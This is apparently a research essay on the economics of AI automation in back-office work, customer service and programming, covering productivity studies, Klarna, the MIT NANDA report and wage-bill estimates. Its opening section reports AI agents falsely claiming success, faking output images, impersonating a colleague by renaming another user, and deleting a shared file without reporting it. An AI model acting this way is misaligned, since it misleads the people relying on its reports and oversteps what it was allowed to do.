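An agent that works overnight is useful only if the company can trust its account of what it did. When models failed in Shepard and Salimans's test, they usually reported success. Opus 4.7 did so in 72 percent of its failures, GPT 5.4 in 84 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91 percent. For example, a model given 12 emails to process would often handle only some of them and then write a summary as if it had finished.

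Sometimes the model takes a dishonest shortcut. In TheAgentCompany, one agent couldn't find on the chat system the colleague it needed to ask, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, put the rate at 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

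An agent with a low cheating rate can still write an incomplete report. It may avoid every forbidden shortcut but fail to mention an obstacle that blocked its work, such as a missing file. In the valve example, that file could be the warehouse's delivery record. If the agent doesn't report that the record is missing, the approver sees an invoice with no apparent problem.

A second model can review the work but may rate it too highly. On the Remote Labor Index, automated judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

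Accounts departments have an advantage in checking an agent's work, because much of what they do leaves records they can compare without relying on the agent's own report. They can check that the mailbox and the ledger contain the same number of invoices, and that the ledger matches the supplier's monthly statement.

### What the tests leave out

People who design a test have to put all the information the model needs somewhere in the test. In a real office, some of that information may not be written down, because the people who need it already know it. For example, a clerk may know that one supplier's invoices always arrive before the goods, or that the plant manager wants a phone call before anyone disputes a local firm's bill.

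Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tries to recreate some of this mess for tax work, with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her, as a good accountant would have without being asked, that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed.

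The Anthropic Economic Index of September 2025 contains a rough measure of how much background information models need. Appel and colleagues compared the length of what API customers sent to Claude with the length of its replies, for more than 2,000 kinds of task. A task with 1 percent more input had, on average, 0.38 percent more output. At that rate, a task with ten times as much input has about 2.4 times as much output. Customers pay for every input token, so they have a reason to send only what the model needs. Appel and colleagues treat long outputs as a sign of complex work and conclude that complex tasks need disproportionately more background information.

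Output length is a crude measure of complexity. The decision to pay a disputed invoice can be a single word, even if it depends on three years of emails. Some models also perform worse with very long inputs, which might explain part of the pattern. Still, the practical point is convincing. The code that a coding agent needs is usually in one place, while the information needed for a sales plan may be partly in a customer database and partly in the heads of the people who manage the account. Appel and colleagues add that one missing item, such as inaccessible internal data or a regulatory approval, can stop a firm from using a model for a task at all.

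If the warehouse runs on old software with no API, an agent has to read the screens and click the buttons as a person would. Shepard and Salimans note that this takes much more computing than using an API, and they left it out of their test.

They also left out logins. In a real company, somebody has to decide which account the agent uses and what that account can do. An agent with a senior clerk's full rights may be able to change suppliers' bank details, while one with very narrow rights may be unable to open the delivery note that would settle the question of the missing valves.

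Auditors need to know who approved a payment and on what evidence. Software can record every document an agent opened and every change it made, probably more thoroughly than a clerk would. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than this record, because a model can write a sensible reason for a decision it reached another way.

Somebody also has to answer for mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, gave government clients in Australia and Canada reports in 2025 that both contained numerous fabrications. Deloitte refunded part of its fee for the Australian report. The manufacturer would similarly bear the loss if its agent paid for 20 valves that never arrived, unless its contract made the software supplier liable. A finance director therefore has a reason to keep a person responsible for large payments even if the model makes fewer mistakes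 than the clerk did.

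## What have firms gained from automating customer service and back-office work?

Customer service has the best-measured gains of any business process. In the largest studies, models helped staff answer customers rather than replacing them, and beginners gained the most. Evidence about whole companies is weaker. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, says it has saved $60 million with a model that answers customers itself. But only 37 percent of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey attribute any effect on operating profit to AI.

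### Support workers with an AI assistant

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), covers 5,172 people who answered technical questions for a large American company that sells software to small businesses. Most of them worked in the Philippines, some for outsourcing firms, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes. The study followed them as the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions. The assistant's developer had trained it to give extra weight to chats by the company's best workers.

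Workers with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour, an increase of 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Their chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and they handled more chats at once. The share of problems solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed, so on average workers got faster without lowering quality.

Managers chose which workers got the assistant first, and the workers they picked were already solving more problems than the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each worker's results before and after, and used workers without the assistant to account for changes that affected everyone, such as tax season. A simpler comparison that ignores differences between workers gives a gain of 24 percent. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, and its results suggest a similar gain, although the researchers had no data on the control group.

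The gains varied widely between workers. The least skilled and newest workers solved about 30 percent more problems per hour. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months who didn't. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. This pattern would fit with the assistant mainly passing on what the best workers already do. During outages, when workers received no suggestions, they still did better than before they had the assistant, which indicates that they had learned some of these practices.

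A newer experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba found much smaller gains. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,940 recently hired support workers at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The assistant shortened chats by 1.1 percent, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, as they did after 38 percent of chats.

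One reason for the small effect is that workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using the suggestions, rather than just having access to them, shortened chats by 4.1 percent. There was probably also less time to save than in technical support. The work was simpler, with customers asking about refunds, exchanges and deliveries. A chatbot had already dealt with the easiest requests, and workers had a library of standard replies.

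The assistant made the fifth of workers with the highest previous ratings perform worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These workers often had several chats open, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each one.

Tan argues convincingly that customer service is one of the easiest uses of AI to justify, because it has written procedures, clear measures of success and a person to take over when the model gets stuck. But Tan also expects any test of an AI agent against existing service to show more requests answered, more of them resolved and happier customers, all at lower cost. Alibaba's experiment doesn't refute this, because it tested an assistant and not a replacement, but it is a reason for doubt. Customers' problems went unsolved as often as before, which Alibaba would have missed if it had measured only speed and ratings.

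A call centre that solves 15 percent more problems per hour needs about 13 percent fewer hours to solve the same number. According to industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, about 60 percent of call centre workers leave each year. A centre with 100 workers loses about five a month at that rate, and could shrink to 87 in less than three months by not replacing them. Few other departments could turn saved time into lower costs so quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have no data on wages or total employment, so they can't say whether the company cut staff this way or what its return was after paying for the assistant.

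The assistant may also encourage companies to move support work abroad. It improved workers' English, especially outside the United States, and helped new workers become productive sooner. Both effects make beginners in lower-wage countries more attractive to hire. An American company could then move a job to Manila instead of automating it, at least until an AI agent can do the work for less.

### Accountants with AI software

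In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2025) studied accounting, which is closer to back-office work. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025 and worked with a company that sells AI accounting software. The company's records covered hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms (MIT Sloan, *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*). The software could, for example, suggest which ledger account a payment belonged in.

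According to results quoted in the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), accountants who used AI served 55 percent more clients a week than those who didn't. Heavy users spent about 3.5 fewer hours a week on data entry and used the time to talk to clients and check work. Users finished the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, after about two weeks instead of three. They also sorted transactions into 12 percent more accounts, which makes the records more detailed.

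The 55 percent figure is too large to be the effect of the software alone. Someone who saves 3.5 hours out of 40 has time for about 10 percent more clients, if each client takes as long as before. AI may have sped up other tasks too, but accountants with many clients also have more reason to buy the software. Choi and Xie recognise that the firms in their data chose to use AI, and they planned an experiment to avoid this problem. In a pilot, accountants randomly assigned AI help sorted transactions faster and more accurately than those without it, which supports a real gain but not one of 55 percent.

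In the survey, 62 percent of the accountants said they were concerned about errors. They had some reason to be, because accountants tended to accept the software's suggestions even when those suggestions were uncertain. Experienced accountants were more careful. They used AI more for sorting transactions and less for accruals, which require recording a cost in the right month even if the bill comes later.

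All three studies measure what support workers or accountants gain from AI help while they remain responsible for each case. Those gains may be a poor guide to what a company gains when an AI agent handles the whole case. Experiments of this size on claims, payroll or procurement seem to be rare, so most evidence on those processes comes from surveys and companies' own reports.

### Klarna's AI customer service

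In 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's technology that answers customers directly instead of helping staff do so. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all customer chats. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of that year. GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) also gives his figure of $60 million in savings.

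Klarna's saving per job depends on which period the $60 million covers. If it covers one year, Klarna saved about $70,000 for each of the 853 jobs, which would be a lot for work that companies often send to countries with lower wages. If it covers the whole period since early 2024, the saving was about $40,000 per job per year, which is easier to believe.

Klarna cut staff and paused hiring in 2024, then partly reversed course by bringing back more human customer service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said the company had "overpivoted" to AI. In mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide a VIP service while AI handled the easy questions. Sacra describes reports that Klarna was recruiting some of these people from its own customers, to log in when demand was high.

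Klarna kept its AI customer service assistant and attributed a growing amount of work to it, though critics of automation sometimes treat the company's experience as proof that AI customer service failed. Klarna seems to have learned that some customers or problems need a person, and that it can save money without automating every request.

Klarna's company-wide figures are hard to connect to customer service. In February 2026, Klarna reported that its revenue had grown by 104 percent since the last quarter of 2022, while operating expenses had fallen by 8 percent and the number of employees by 49 percent. Klarna gives AI much of the credit, but the comparison begins more than a year before the assistant existed. And if the support workers it replaced were employed by outsourcing firms, the fall in Klarna's employee numbers doesn't include them.

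Klarna's profits also depend heavily on how many shoppers repay their loans. In the last quarter of 2025, the money it set aside for bad loans fell from 0.72 to 0.65 percent of the value of purchases. On $30 billion of purchases, that difference is $21 million, more than a quarter of the $60 million that the assistant is supposed to have saved. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 revenue grew by 12 percent and the adjusted operating result was positive, but Klarna still made a net loss. An outsider can't tell from these figures how much larger the loss would have been without AI.

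### The MIT NANDA report

The claim that back-office automation brings the best return, while budgets go to sales and marketing, comes largely from *The GenAI Divide* by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025). They wrote it for NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

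The most successful companies in the report saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing. Financial firms saved $1 million a year on outsourced risk checks. Companies also cut payments to outside agencies for creative work and content by 30 percent. This last saving is a return from writing, although the report counts it as a back-office gain.

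Firms have good reason to expect savings on outsourcing. If a model saves a manufacturer's accounts clerk an hour a day, the manufacturer still pays the clerk's full salary, but if it lets the manufacturer cancel a $3 million contract with an outside firm, the manufacturer stops spending that money and does not have to find other work for the people who did the job. Replacing an outside firm may also be easier than reorganising a department, because the contract already specifies the work and how to measure it.

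These figures are weak evidence of how large the return is, though, because Challapally and colleagues don't say how many companies achieved the savings or what they spent to get them. A saving of $2 million would be 40 percent of a $5 million outsourcing bill but only 1 percent of a $200 million one. The report is also inconsistent about jobs. It says the gains came without significant cuts to the workforce, but elsewhere it puts cuts in customer support and administrative processing at 5 to 20 percent in these companies.

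The claim about budgets is even weaker. Challapally and colleagues asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 among different functions. The report puts the share for sales and marketing at about 50 percent in some passages and about 70 percent in another. Its chart covers sales and marketing, operations, customer service, and finance and procurement, but not software engineering, so it can't show whether back-office work returns more than programming. Menlo Ventures, by contrast, estimates that companies actually spent far more on coding than on marketing in 2025.

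### What the 95 percent figure means

The report became famous for its 95 percent figure. The Fortune article *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) said that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and many other outlets repeated the number. The report's own summary says that 95 percent of organisations get no return from generative AI. Neither statement matches the chart that appears to be the source, in which 60 percent of organisations had investigated AI tools made for a specific task, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had successfully put one into use.

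Wiblin (2026) points out that 80 percent of the organisations never ran such a pilot, so they can't have had one that failed. Of the 20 percent that did, a quarter succeeded, or 5 percent of all the organisations. Goedecke calculates a success rate of 8.3 percent among the organisations that investigated a tool, and adds that some of these may have decided against a project after looking into it. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the report contains no data to support the 95 percent figure.

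The sample is too small to make any of these percentages reliable. Wiblin suspects that the 5 percent represents two or three of the 52 organisations interviewed. If it was three, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1 to 16 percent. The success rate among pilots is even less certain, because three successes in about ten pilots would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Wiblin's arithmetic is right, but a quarter is no more reliable an estimate than 5 percent.

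The report also defines success in two different ways. In one place, a tool succeeded if users or executives said it had produced a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In another, success meant use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the researchers assessed the return six months after the pilot, which is short for a system that has to connect to a ledger and get through an audit. According to the report, about two-thirds of projects with outside suppliers and one-third of internal ones reached deployment, which is hard to reconcile with a 95 percent failure rate.

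Wiblin also criticises the report for not disclosing its authors' interests. All four work on AI agents in some way, and the report concludes that companies need agents that remember and learn, and names NANDA as part of the solution. Tan, who has the opposite interest because his firm invests in AI start-ups, finds the 95 percent figure hard to believe because 29 percent of the Fortune 500 are paying customers of a leading AI start-up and have moved beyond a pilot. However, those companies may be paying without earning a return.

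Even if we ignore the percentages, the report offers a few unverified examples and a plausible explanation of why replacing an outsourcing contract could pay well, but it gives no reliable ranking of uses.

### Savings by department

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison from McKinsey's survey, which covered 97 countries. The survey asked respondents whose organisations used AI in a function how AI had changed that function's costs and revenue over the past year. The table gives the share who reported each result for nine of the 11 functions. It leaves out manufacturing and human resources, for which the survey results give no revenue figures.

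| Function | Any fall in costs | Costs down by more than 10% | Any rise in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain management | 41% | 13% | 29% |
| Service operations | 38% | 13% | 31% |
| Manufacturing | 37% | 9% | – |
| Marketing and sales | 34% | 11% | 37% |
| Human resources | 33% | 13% | – |
| Software engineering | 33% | 13% | 31% |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 31% | 16% | 26% |
| Product and service development | 31% | 13% | 36% |
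| IT | 28% | 10% | 23% |

Service operations, the closest match to customer service, ranks near the top for lower costs, and software engineering ranks in the middle. This is weak evidence that business processes return more to buyers than programming does, because the gap between the two is only five percentage points and could easily be chance if about 400 people answered for each function. The two are level on cost reductions of more than 10 percent, and corporate finance is slightly ahead of both.

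Eleven percent of respondents said AI had raised revenue in software engineering by more than 10 percent, a higher share than for any other function. This makes sense for companies that sell software, because faster programming can give them more to sell, while faster accounting rarely brings in new customers.

The survey also covers every kind of AI. Factories and warehouses were using older machine learning to predict demand and inspect parts long before they had language models, so the high positions of supply chains and manufacturing may have little to do with invoices or emails. The table also counts respondents rather than dollars. A survey like this would make a 15 percent saving on a $20 million software department, worth $3 million, look more successful than a 5 percent saving on a $200 million customer service budget, worth $10 million.

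### Why so few companies report higher profit

In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. The 37 percent figure was about the same in 2025, even though the share of organisations that had expanded AI use beyond trials rose from 38 to 44 percent. Only 6 percent of respondents both attributed at least 5 percent of operating profit to AI and described its effect as significant.

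People's estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, as METR's trial with programmers showed, so the true gap may be smaller than it looks. Part of the gap also exists because savings in one department can be small relative to a company's total profit. Suppose a company has an operating profit of $100 million and spends $20 million on customer service. If AI cuts that spending by 10 percent, profit rises by $2 million, or 2 percent. Sales, wages and exchange rates can easily change profit by more than that in a year, so a manager could see customer service costs fall without seeing any effect on the company's profit. Many respondents also held junior or middle positions and may not have known what affected profit.

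Employers also often keep paying for the hours that AI saves. In McKinsey's survey, 14 percent of respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped reduce total headcount over the past year, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

Managers have overestimated how often AI would lead to workforce cuts. In 2025, 32 percent expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, more than twice the share who later reported that it had. They most often expected cuts in service operations and supply chain management, but in every function fewer respondents reported cuts than had predicted them. The share expecting cuts over the next year has risen to 39 percent. If managers overestimate by the same proportion again, about 17 percent will report cuts in 2027.

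Companies may also speed up one step and leave the rest of the process unchanged. Suppose a model cuts the time a manufacturer's clerk spends on an invoice from five minutes to one, but the invoice then waits six days for a director's approval. The supplier gets paid no sooner, and the manufacturer still needs somebody to chase the director. To gain more, the manufacturer would have to change the approval rules or give the clerk other work.

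Tinkoff and colleagues find some support for this explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the 6 percent with large gains had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. But this group has only 92 respondents, and a well-managed company may be more likely both to redesign its work and to make money from AI. McKinsey also sells advice on such redesigns. The finding is plausible, but it doesn't show that an average company would get the same result by copying these companies.

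A company that lowers its costs may not keep the savings. For example, several outsourcing firms might charge $5 to answer a customer request, and a model might cut their cost by $1 per request. If one firm drops its price to $4.20 to win a large contract, the others have to follow. After a year, the firms earn little more than before, and most of the savings have gone to their clients. If those clients also compete on price, the savings eventually reach shoppers. The economy gains the full dollar per request, but a survey of the outsourcing firms would show almost no effect on profit.

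### The productivity J-curve

A more optimistic explanation is that the profits will come later. Brynjolfsson and the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a major new technology, a company first has to train people, reorganise work and build new systems. Its accounts record most of this as a cost, although it is partly an investment. Measured productivity therefore falls or stagnates at first, then rises when the investment pays off.

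A hypothetical insurer has 100 claims staff who settle 10,000 claims a month. For a year, ten of them redesign the process around a language model while the other 90 settle 9,000 claims a month, so measured output per employee falls by 10 percent. After the redesign, each person can settle 120 claims a month instead of 100, and the insurer needs only about 83 people for its 10,000 claims. The redesign took ten person-years of work and saves about 17 a year, so the insurer recovers that time in roughly seven months. A survey at the end of the first year would record the drop in output but none of the savings.

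This argument does not distinguish a project that will fail from one that will succeed, because both can look the same in the first year. An insurer whose redesign will never work also has ten people away from their normal jobs and no results. Unless the theory specifies when profits should appear, anyone who wants to believe in them can always say that companies are still at the bottom of the curve.

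Earlier research on AI is inconclusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two studies from 2022. Acemoglu and others found no detectable link between companies' investment in AI tools and their results, while Babina and others found that companies that invested in AI later grew faster and had higher market values. Both studies came out before most companies used language models, and companies that adopt AI differ from the rest in many other ways, which could also affect their results.

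McKinsey's flat result counts somewhat against a short J-curve, because nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations were already using AI in 2025, yet the share reporting an effect on profit had not grown a year later. But many had only chatbots in 2025, which require little redesign. The share of large organisations taking agents beyond trials rose from 27 to 40 percent during the year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22 percent, so many large organisations have probably just begun paying for the change. If delay is the main explanation, large organisations should start reporting higher profits from AI in the next survey or two, well before small ones.

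## How much paid work is there to automate in each category?

American employers pay office and administrative staff about $915 billion a year in wages, nearly four times what they pay software developers. This gap is the main reason to expect process automation to overtake programming. But many office staff don't process invoices or claims, and firms and AI companies would gain only a fraction of any wage bill.

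### Wage bills by occupation

A wage bill is the number of jobs multiplied by the average wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives both numbers for May 2025.

| Occupation | Jobs | Mean wage | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 17,753,430 | $51,560 | $915 billion |
| Customer service representatives (part of the office group) | 2,595,750 | $46,590 | $121 billion |
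| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 | $250 billion |
| Writers and editors | 185,130 | $90,730 | $17 billion |

The survey samples about 1.1 million workplaces, so these numbers are much more reliable than anything else in the calculation. They exclude benefits, overtime and the self-employed. Leaving out the self-employed probably matters most for writers, many of whom are freelance.

The office group is a poor match for business processes because it includes about 508,000 postal workers and 910,000 receptionists. A narrower count includes only the occupations closest to invoices, payroll, claims and customer requests. Financial clerks, such as bookkeepers and payroll clerks, earn $131 billion in total, customer service representatives $121 billion and insurance claims clerks $11 billion. Claims adjusters, who are outside the office group, add $26 billion. The total is $289 billion,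 about the same as the $301 billion for programming, including programmers, testers and web developers. The narrower count is too low, though, because secretaries and general office clerks also do some process work.

Most people who write at work have job titles other than writer. If managers and business and finance staff spend a tenth of their time writing, which is a guess, their writing costs about $260 billion a year, slightly more than all software developers earn.

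### From wages to savings

The usual estimate multiplies the wage bill by three percentages:

annual savings = wage bill × share of tasks a model can do × share of firms that adopt × proportion of cost saved

vendor revenue = annual savings × share that sellers can charge for

"Share of tasks" should mean the share of paid time, because a task that takes a clerk ten minutes a month matters less than one that takes all morning. But researchers usually have only ratings of what models could do.

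*The share of firms that adopt* should give more weight to firms with larger wage bills and count only firms that use a model for the work in question. In the surveys described earlier, AI use ranges from a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten organisations, but most of those surveys don't measure adoption this way.

*The proportion of cost saved* is the saving after paying for integration and checking, but before paying the AI company. In experiments, the time saved ranged from about 1 percent per chat at Alibaba to 40 percent on short writing tasks. Some experiments already cover everything a worker does, so multiplying their results by a share of tasks would understate the saving. For example, the software company's support workers needed about 13 percent fewer hours across all their chats.

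*The share that sellers can charge for* depends on competition and on how they set prices, and is probably the least certain of all.

The percentages in this example are assumptions:

| Occupation | Tasks a model can do | Firms adopting | Cost saved | Annual savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 60% | 50% | 30% | $22.5 billion |
| Office and administrative support | 50% | 25% | 20% | $22.9 billion |
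| Customer service representatives | 60% | 30% | 25% | $5.4 billion |
| Writers and editors | 60% | 50% | 30% | $1.5 billion |

The estimated savings are the same for office work and programming, even though half as many firms adopt LLMs for office work and each saves a smaller proportion. But errors in the percentages multiply, so if all three for office work are too low by a factor of 1.5, the true savings are more than three times the estimate.

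AI companies can earn very different shares of what their buyers save. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer in April 2026. Over a year that would be about $10,300, or 7 percent of an average American developer's wage. If the agent saves a fifth of the developer's time, worth about $29,600, Anthropic gets around 35 percent of the saving. By contrast, if a clerk who earns $25 an hour spends one minute on an invoice instead of five, the firm saves about $1.65, while the tokens in the earlier illustration cost 1.4 cents, less than 1 percent of the saving.

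At those rates, AI companies would collect about $8 billion from programming and $0.2 billion from office work, although buyers save roughly the same amount on each. The real difference is probably smaller, because the company that He and colleagues studied set no limit on AI spending, and an agent that investigates disputed invoices would use far more tokens than one that reads a single page. An AI company could also charge by the case, and at 30 cents per invoice it would keep 18 percent of the saving.

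The $8 billion is far below the half-trillion-dollar coding market estimated by Sacerdote, a hedge fund manager, in 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Sacerdote noticed that some Anthropic employees used $100 of tokens a day, took this to mean $20,000 to $30,000 a year, and multiplied that by 20 million coders worldwide. Few coders are likely to use as many tokens as heavy users at an AI company, and in many countries $25,000 would be most of a programmer's pay. Even at $10,300 each, the total would be only about $206 billion.

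### How far office work can lag behind

Office work's larger wage bill can make up for slower adoption and smaller savings. The wage bill for the whole office group is 3.66 times that for software developers alone. Office work therefore saves more in total if the product of its three percentages is more than 1/3.66, or about 27 percent, of the same product for programming.

Suppose models can do the same share of tasks in both. If adoption and the proportion saved lag equally, each can fall to the square root of 0.27, or 52 percent of its level in programming. So if half of firms adopt models for programming and save 30 percent, office work needs about 26 percent of firms saving about 16 percent to draw level. The answer changes a great deal with the choice of occupations:

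| Office work | Programming | Break-even product | Break-even if adoption and savings lag equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office group, $915 billion | Software developers, $250 billion | 27% | 52% each |
| Whole office group, $915 billion | Wider group, $301 billion | 33% | 57% each |
| Narrow count, $289 billion | Software developers, $250 billion | 87% | 93% each |
| Narrow count, $289 billion | Wider group, $301 billion | 104% | 102% each |

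In the last row, office work has no head start and has to do slightly better than programming.

Nobody has measured how far office work lags behind computer work in savings, but Anthropic's usage data gives a rough idea of how far it lags in use. In the November 2025 sample, 46 percent of API records were computer and mathematical tasks and 13 percent were office and administrative ones. American workers in the whole computer and mathematical group earn about $632 billion a year. Per dollar of wages, computer work generated about five times as many records as office work. If savings were proportional to use, office work would save about 20 percent as much per dollar of wages as computer work. It would need to save 69 percent as much to match this larger group's total savings. The comparison mixes worldwide use with American wages, and a record for an invoice may save more or less than a record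 for a bug, but a fivefold gap is large enough to take seriously.

### Which tasks could a model do?

The best-known estimates of the share of tasks that language models could speed up come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which people and GPT-4 rated each task description in O\*NET. A task counted as "exposed" if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. The ratings distinguished tasks that a model could speed up by itself, such as drafting a letter, from those that needed extra software, such as finding an answer in a company's records. About 80 percent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and about 19 percent had jobs in which at least half were.

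These ratings also produced the earlier estimate that models could in theory do at least 90 percent of the tasks in both computer and office jobs, so they can't explain why programmers use models so much more.

These ratings are also easy to misread as forecasts of job losses. If a model halves the time for 90 percent of a clerk's tasks, and every task takes equally long, the clerk's hours fall by 45 percent, not 90. The raters also judged only descriptions of tasks and did not test a model on them in a real office.

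Anthropic later tried to correct for this by weighting each task by its importance to the job and by how often Claude appeared to succeed at it. Data entry keyers and database architects were among the occupations where Claude could do a large part of the job. Their combined wage bill is only about $15 billion, so a highly exposed occupation can still be a small market. Actual use is also much more concentrated than the ratings suggest. The ten most common tasks made up 32 percent of Anthropic's API records in November 2025, up from 28 percent in August.

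### Acemoglu's calculation for the whole economy

The economist Daron Acemoglu used a similar chain in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. The estimate relies on Hulten's theorem that when costs fall slightly in part of an economy, productivity rises by roughly that part's share of output times the percentage saved.

Acemoglu took an estimate that about 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support, to get 27 percent of labour costs. Since labour is only a little over half of total costs, the overall saving is about 14.4 percent:

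0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easier for AI than many of the rest.

The 23 percent is the most questionable input. It came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a separate system for each task, whereas one language model can do thousands. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same method with other published estimates and found gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. That median annual gain is about equal to the total gain Acemoglu expected over ten years.

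Neither calculation includes the coding agents of 2026 or ranks programming against office work, and Acemoglu's also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries. They are useful here mainly for showing how much the estimates depend on what share of the tasks a model could do is worth automating. Acemoglu's calculation excludes more than three-quarters of the exposed tasks because they are not worth automating.

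### Work that firms already outsource

As explained earlier, firms can cancel an outsourcing contract more easily than they can turn salaried time into savings. Grand View Research put worldwide spending on business process outsourcing at about $300 billion in 2024. Much of that money pays people outside the United States, so it adds to the American wage bills and would roughly double the narrow count of $289 billion. If models took over a quarter of this work at half the price, clients would save about $37 billion a year, more than the example's savings for the whole American office group.

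Clients save less by automating each outsourced job, however. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned about $38 billion in 2024 and employed about 1.8 million people, according to its trade association. That is about $21,000 per worker to cover wages, offices and profit, which is less than half the average wage of an American customer service representative. A model that costs less than an American worker may still cost more than a Filipino worker once the client pays for checking and integration.

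Firms also outsource programming. Estimates of worldwide spending on outsourced IT services, which include much software development, are usually larger than estimates of spending on outsourced business processes. So although outsourcing is a reason to expect quick savings in the back office, it doesn't clearly favour process automation over programming.

### The $40 trillion estimate

Anthropic's prospectus uses a far larger figure, more than $40 trillion a year in economic value from knowledge workers, as Lorica reports. That is nearly four times the total wages of all 155 million jobs in the American survey, including those of cooks and nurses. Listed American technology companies earned a total of $2.4 trillion last year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, written when reports still put Anthropic's figure at $30 trillion.

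A company's total addressable market is what it could sell if every possible customer bought from it. For ordinary software, that would be firms' software budgets. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2026) that because Claude can replace the whole of some work, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Wages for that work are a reasonable measure of the most firms could save, but no firm would pay as much for a model as for a person, since it would then have no reason to switch.

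*硅谷观察｜Anthropic的30万亿美元叙事* (陆, 2026) gives an example in which a firm cuts the cost of a job from $100 to $60. The firm might keep $20 of the $40 saved, while a cloud provider and the seller of the finished agent get $5 each. Competition passes some of the remaining $10 on to customers, so the model company gets less than a quarter of the saving.

Applying the office row's percentages to $40 trillion gives savings of $1 trillion a year. A full quarter of that would be $250 billion, for all AI companies together. Investors are counting on more:

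- Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast* gives a figure for Anthropic alone that is not far below the $250 billion.
- Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, calculate that Anthropic needs $519 billion a year by 2031 to justify its valuation. The assumptions they list actually give about $640 billion for a $2 trillion valuation, and $519 billion for one of about $1.6 trillion.
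- The finance professor Aswath Damodaran considers revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036 reasonable, with a range from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026).

All of these are below 4 percent of $40 trillion, but the percentages are small mainly because $40 trillion is so large. Reaching $519 billion while other AI companies also take a share would require adoption or savings several times what the example assumes, or models that do work nobody pays for today.

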